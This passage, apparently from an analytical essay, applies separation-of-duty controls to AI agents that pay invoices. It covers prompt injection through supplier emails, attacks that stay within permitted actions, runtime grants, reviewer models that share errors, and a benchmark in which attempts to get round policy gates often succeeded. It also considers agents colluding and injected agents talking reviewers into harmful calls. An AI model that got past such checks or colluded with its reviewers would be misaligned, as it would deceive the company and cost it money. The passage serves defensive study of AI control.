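| 4,200 for chairs that arrived broken | allows | accepts |
| 4,200 after a clerk has entered the fraudster's account in the bank details | allows | accepts |

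The fourth and fifth rows show why the company needs more than a rule for each call. A rule cannot count earlier payments, because its conditions apply only to the arguments of the current call. The narrower `pay_invoice` tool would make the second, third and fourth proposals impossible, but it would still pay in the last two cases.

### Payments that pass every check and are still wrong

The last two rows illustrate the main objection to this approach. A payment can balance, stay within every limit and still be one the company should not make. Whatever the limits, the agent may choose a bad action from those they permit, through error or because a fraudster influenced it.

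Designers of these systems acknowledge that limiting an agent's actions does not stop every attack. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the privileges the task needs, such as text that persuades an agent to favour one of several valid products. *APEX* (2026) checks each action against a contract that it derives from the user's request before the agent reads untrusted data. It reports no successful attacks on five of six benchmarks and a 0.56% success rate on the sixth. But its guarantee does not cover harmful actions that the request itself permits. For example, a user may authorise a reply based on an email thread, and an attacker who controls the thread may control what the reply contains.

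In *SecureClaw*'s tests, four of the 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded, all through actions that the policy allowed. In three, the action went to a recipient the attacker had chosen, and in the other, a permitted operation changed the wrong item. A rate of 0.64% is low, but AgentDojo's attackers were not deliberately looking for permitted actions, as a fraudster who knew the company's rules would be.

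Limits on actions also do little when the agent fails to act. If an email persuades the agent to ignore a genuine bill, the monitor has no action to block. The company would discover the omission only by regularly reviewing its unpaid invoices.

Defenders of limits can reply that certified programs have the same gap. Clark and Wilson's payment program would also pay for the broken chairs if the warehouse had recorded them as delivered. Certifying the model would not help either, unless the model could find out that the chairs were broken. The objection therefore shows that limits cannot replace judgement, but not that certifying the model would be better.

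The company can permit fewer actions by adding conditions, such as a warehouse inspection before each payment. *SecureClaw* similarly recommends tying permissions to specific recipients and objects. Each new condition takes work to write and may block legitimate payments, and no condition helps if the record it relies on is false. To catch the broken chairs, somebody who has seen them must be able to stop the payment, and the agent must not be able to sign on that person's behalf.

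## Whether separation of duty survives when models hold the duties

To stop the payment for broken chairs, the company needs a second party who can refuse it. Separation of duty provides one, but Clark and Wilson designed it for people. If language models take over several purchasing duties, the company could follow the rule exactly and still have every payment depend on a single judgement.

### Why dividing duties works among people

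Clark and Wilson assumed that staff won't conspire, which is reasonable because a dishonest clerk has to recruit a colleague, who may refuse or report the plan. They also suggested choosing at random who handles each operation, so that "any proposed collusion is only safe by chance". Suppose two of ten clerks plan a fraud that needs both to handle the same invoice. If the system picks two clerks at random for each invoice, it will pick that pair for one invoice in 45 on average.

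In the simplest form of separation of duty, which is static, each person has a fixed set of programs. In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), Nash and Poland objected that offices don't work this way. A purchasing officer with nothing else to do will enter invoices when the clerks have a backlog, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one, but the officer who entered an invoice never verifies it. They therefore proposed a rule based on history. A user may run a transaction on an item if they have permission for that type of transaction and have run no other transaction on that item.

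Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, had already devised a notation for such rules. In an example from Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, a clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it and a different clerk issues the cheque. The voucher carries a list of these steps, and the system replaces each role with a name as the work proceeds:

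| Step | Before anyone acts | After Tom and Dick have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | any clerk | Tom |
| Approve | any supervisor | Dick |
| Issue | any clerk | any clerk except Tom |

Tom can still issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared. The list of who performed each step stays short because a voucher goes through about a dozen steps at most. An account may have hundreds of entries, far more than the company has clerks, so Sandhu allowed programs to change an account only as a side effect of a step on a voucher. He thought history-based separation was easy enough to require, though Clark and Wilson had thought it so difficult that it should be optional.

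Whether someone may do a task can depend on what they have read as well as what they have done. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), modelled a rule for financial analysts who advise competing companies. An analyst who has opened Oil Company A's files may open a bank's files but not Oil Company B's. Each analyst can see the files of at most one company in each group of competitors, so the firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in the largest group.

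Brewer and Nash applied the wall to the person, because a wall around each combination of person and program would let an analyst read both oil companies' files by using two programs. With a language model, it is less clear what the wall should surround. A new session has none of Oil Company A's information unless saved notes carry it over, so separating sessions can protect a secret better than relying on an analyst not to use what they remember. But a second session does not provide an independent opinion, because both sessions use the same weights.

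### Where offices bend the rules

At lunchtime, only one authorised person may be present, and that person may already have handled the invoice. Nash and Poland warned that people will break rules that stop them from continuing, for example by "borrowing" passwords. The two proposed letting another authorised user rerun the earlier step and take responsibility for it, like crossing out a signature on a form and signing in its place.

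They also described the RGL250, a hand-held device that produced authentication codes for payment instructions between banks. A clerk typed in an instruction without logging in, which breaks Clark and Wilson's rule E3. Two officers, one from a Green team and one from a Yellow team, then had to log in and approve it. Managers chose each day which officers were active, to make collusion harder. Banks used several thousand of these devices, and their auditors accepted the controls.

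The clerk could be anonymous because the officers were responsible for the accuracy of what the clerk typed. An agent could replace the clerk on the same terms. The arrangement would weaken only if an agent also replaced an officer, or if the officers approved instructions without reading them.

### What software can split more strictly than an office

An agent doesn't need to lend its credentials to a colleague during a break, and the company can keep them where the model cannot read them. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a runtime, the software that starts agents and carries out their tool calls. In that runtime, no party that can author an effect may also authorise it.

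L3M gives each agent a grant, a record of what it may do. When the agent starts, the runtime turns the grant into tokens, and any operation on files, the network or other programs requires the matching token. Nothing the model reads or writes can create a token. An agent can pass some of its authority to an agent it starts, but it can't add to its own. Eisenach and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that a new agent's grant never exceeds that of the agent that started it.

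The company could use such a runtime to divide the invoice work. One agent would read the supplier's email and write a proposal, with no access to the payment tool. A second agent, with no tools at all, would approve or reject the proposal. An ordinary program would then make the approved payments. A clerk in an office might be able to act as the manager by using an unlocked terminal, but the agent that reads the email would have no similar way to act as the approver.

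These guarantees cover permissions, but the company still has to choose the permissions well. L3M does not prevent a person from giving one agent both duties. Eisenach and colleagues proved properties of individual checks, but they argue without proof that the checks work together. They assume that an injection can take over a model completely and claim only that the model then cannot exceed its grant.

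L3M sends a call to a reviewing model when nobody can undo the call and no token limits its reach. The reviewer, which has no tools, reads the call and the agent's stated reason, then rates the call safe or not. If the reviewer objects, the agent can defend the call in a second round, and if they still disagree, a person decides. Eisenach and colleagues tested this on shell commands in 37 programming tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. The reviewer's first verdict was "safe" about two thirds of the time. About nine in ten second rounds also ended with "safe", and only 2.4% of reviewed calls reached the point where a person would decide.

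The reviewer may have been right to change its verdict, since most commands in ordinary tasks are harmless. But an injected agent could defend a harmful call just as fluently, and the test did not measure how the reviewer would respond. Review also increased model calls by about 85% and tokens by about 50%, with no measurable effect on how many tasks the agent completed.

### Checkers that share mistakes

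By default, L3M's reviewer is a smaller model or the agent's own model. Separate grants keep the agent's permissions apart from the reviewer's, but they don't make the errors of the two independent.

Software engineers had a similar hope for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested it with 27 versions that programmers at two universities wrote from one specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later reported that each version was extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input far more often than expected. Jack Ganssle, editor of The Embedded Muse, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the results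 rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. It adds that, according to later work by Hatton, using several versions can improve reliability even when they are not independent.

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they might be expected to share even more mistakes. Several measurements support this:

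- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
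- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models that judged other systems' answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for judging, and found that the two kinds made errors in the same places.

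None of these studies tested invoices. But they make it possible to estimate how much a second checker is worth. Suppose each of two checkers misses 5% of false invoices. If p is that rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same invoice is

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

If the two checkers are independent, ρ is 0 and the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If ρ is 0.21, the average Hossain and colleagues report, the chance is 0.0025 + 0.21 × 0.0475, or about 1.25%.

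| Correlation between misses | Both miss | False invoices paid out of 10,000 | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 25 | 5% |
| 0.21 | 1.25% | 125 | 25% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 5% | 500 | 100% |

A single checker would let 500 false invoices through, and a moderately correlated second checker would stop 375 of them. A company that assumed the two checkers were independent would expect only a fifth of its actual losses. Losses could be even higher, because Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlation among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies.

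The calculation also assumes that false invoices arrive at random. A fraudster who finds wording that fools one copy of a model will probably fool a second copy that reads the same email, and choosing the checkers at random from a pool of copies would not help.

The company can reduce this risk by giving the checkers different information. A checker that sees only the order, the delivery record and the proposed payment can't read an instruction hidden in the email. But the agent that read the email may still pass the checker a false claim, such as "the supplier has confirmed the new account". Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the reason an agent gives its reviewer may leave out where a value came from.

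Agents that can reach each other may also cooperate in ways nobody planned. Fear of dismissal discourages clerks from colluding, even if they share an office. A company can't count on an equivalent fear in a model, so it has to control any channels its agents could use to communicate, including shared files.

### An experiment with four roles

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a division of duties over a computer's commands and files. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor later reviews the log. The planner is a language model, which Jing assumes an attacker may control. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules.

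Jing wrote 313 test cases. They consisted of 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get round the rules, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 cases with broken components. The headline results come from the 117 attempts to get round the rules that could actually have run:

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0 of 54 |
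| A simple rule-based gate | 43.6% | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files a program may change. Of the 106 attacks that the last arrangement stopped, the simple gate accounted for 64, the rest of the four-role design for 15 and the sandbox for 27, so most of the protection came from fixed rules and the operating system. The sandbox caused the six refusals by blocking actions that the gate had approved. With only 54 legitimate tasks, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

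The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 took effect, or 7.6%. The percentages nearly match, but none of those five was among the attacks the simulation had predicted would succeed. Jing is the paper's only author and wrote the benchmark, and the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

The experiment provides some evidence about using a model as the gate. Jing told three models to require approval before any dangerous action and asked them to judge a smaller sample of cases. Out of 59 attempts to get round the rules, 53 succeeded with Claude Opus 5, 56 with a DeepSeek model and all 59 with GPT-6 Astra. These figures probably overstate how many attempts would succeed with a human approver, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request.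 But the models were also inconsistent when asked about the same case five times. All five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

When two programs wrote to the auditor's log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight programs 31.32% did. Jing fixed this by making the programs take turns, which made each write about 4.5 times slower. A company with many agents would need the same fix, since an auditor cannot review a payment missing from the log.

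Jing excluded collusion between agents. The results therefore support separating a model from a program that checks it, but they provide no evidence about separating one model from another.

### Who should hold the second duty

Suppose that an agent proposes each payment and something else has to approve it. The company could give the approval to another model, a rule-based program or a person:

| What the agent proposes | Another model | A rule-based program | A person |
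|---|---|---|---|
| 42,000 for an invoice of 4,200 | probably refuses, but may misread the invoice in the same way | refuses if there is an order to compare | refuses if they compare the figures |
| 4,200 to the account in the email | may believe the same email | refuses | refuses if they call the supplier |
| 4,200 for chairs that arrived broken | approves if the records show a delivery | approves if the records show a delivery | refuses if they have seen the chairs |
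| A consultant's bill that is far too high | may notice | approves unless it breaks a limit | may notice |
| 300 payments in one day | can review them all | can review them all | will probably stop reading closely |

The program and the agent fail for different reasons, so their errors should be less correlated than those of two models. A programmer may forget a rule, but a persuasive email can't change the rules in the program. The program is therefore the best choice wherever the company can write down what makes a payment wrong.

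Of the three, only a person can learn something that is in neither the email nor the records. People are therefore most useful for checking new bank accounts and disputed deliveries, provided the other 300 payments don't take up their attention.

Another model is most useful for judging what no rule covers, such as the consultant's bill. The company can limit the harm from errors the models share by letting this model refuse payments but not approve them. A mistaken refusal would delay a bill, and any bad bill the model missed would still need approval from the program or the person.

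Separation also has to cover the people who build these checks. By 1990, some auditors were arguing that once programs made the decisions, one program could prepare, approve and issue a payment, as long as its programmer did not also use it. Sandhu disagreed and wanted three separate programs, with no programmer able to modify all three. For the payments agent, the person who writes its standing instructions should not also write the rules for the program that checks it. If models from a single developer fill all three roles, the developer can change every step with one update, which Sandhu wanted no programmer to be able to do.
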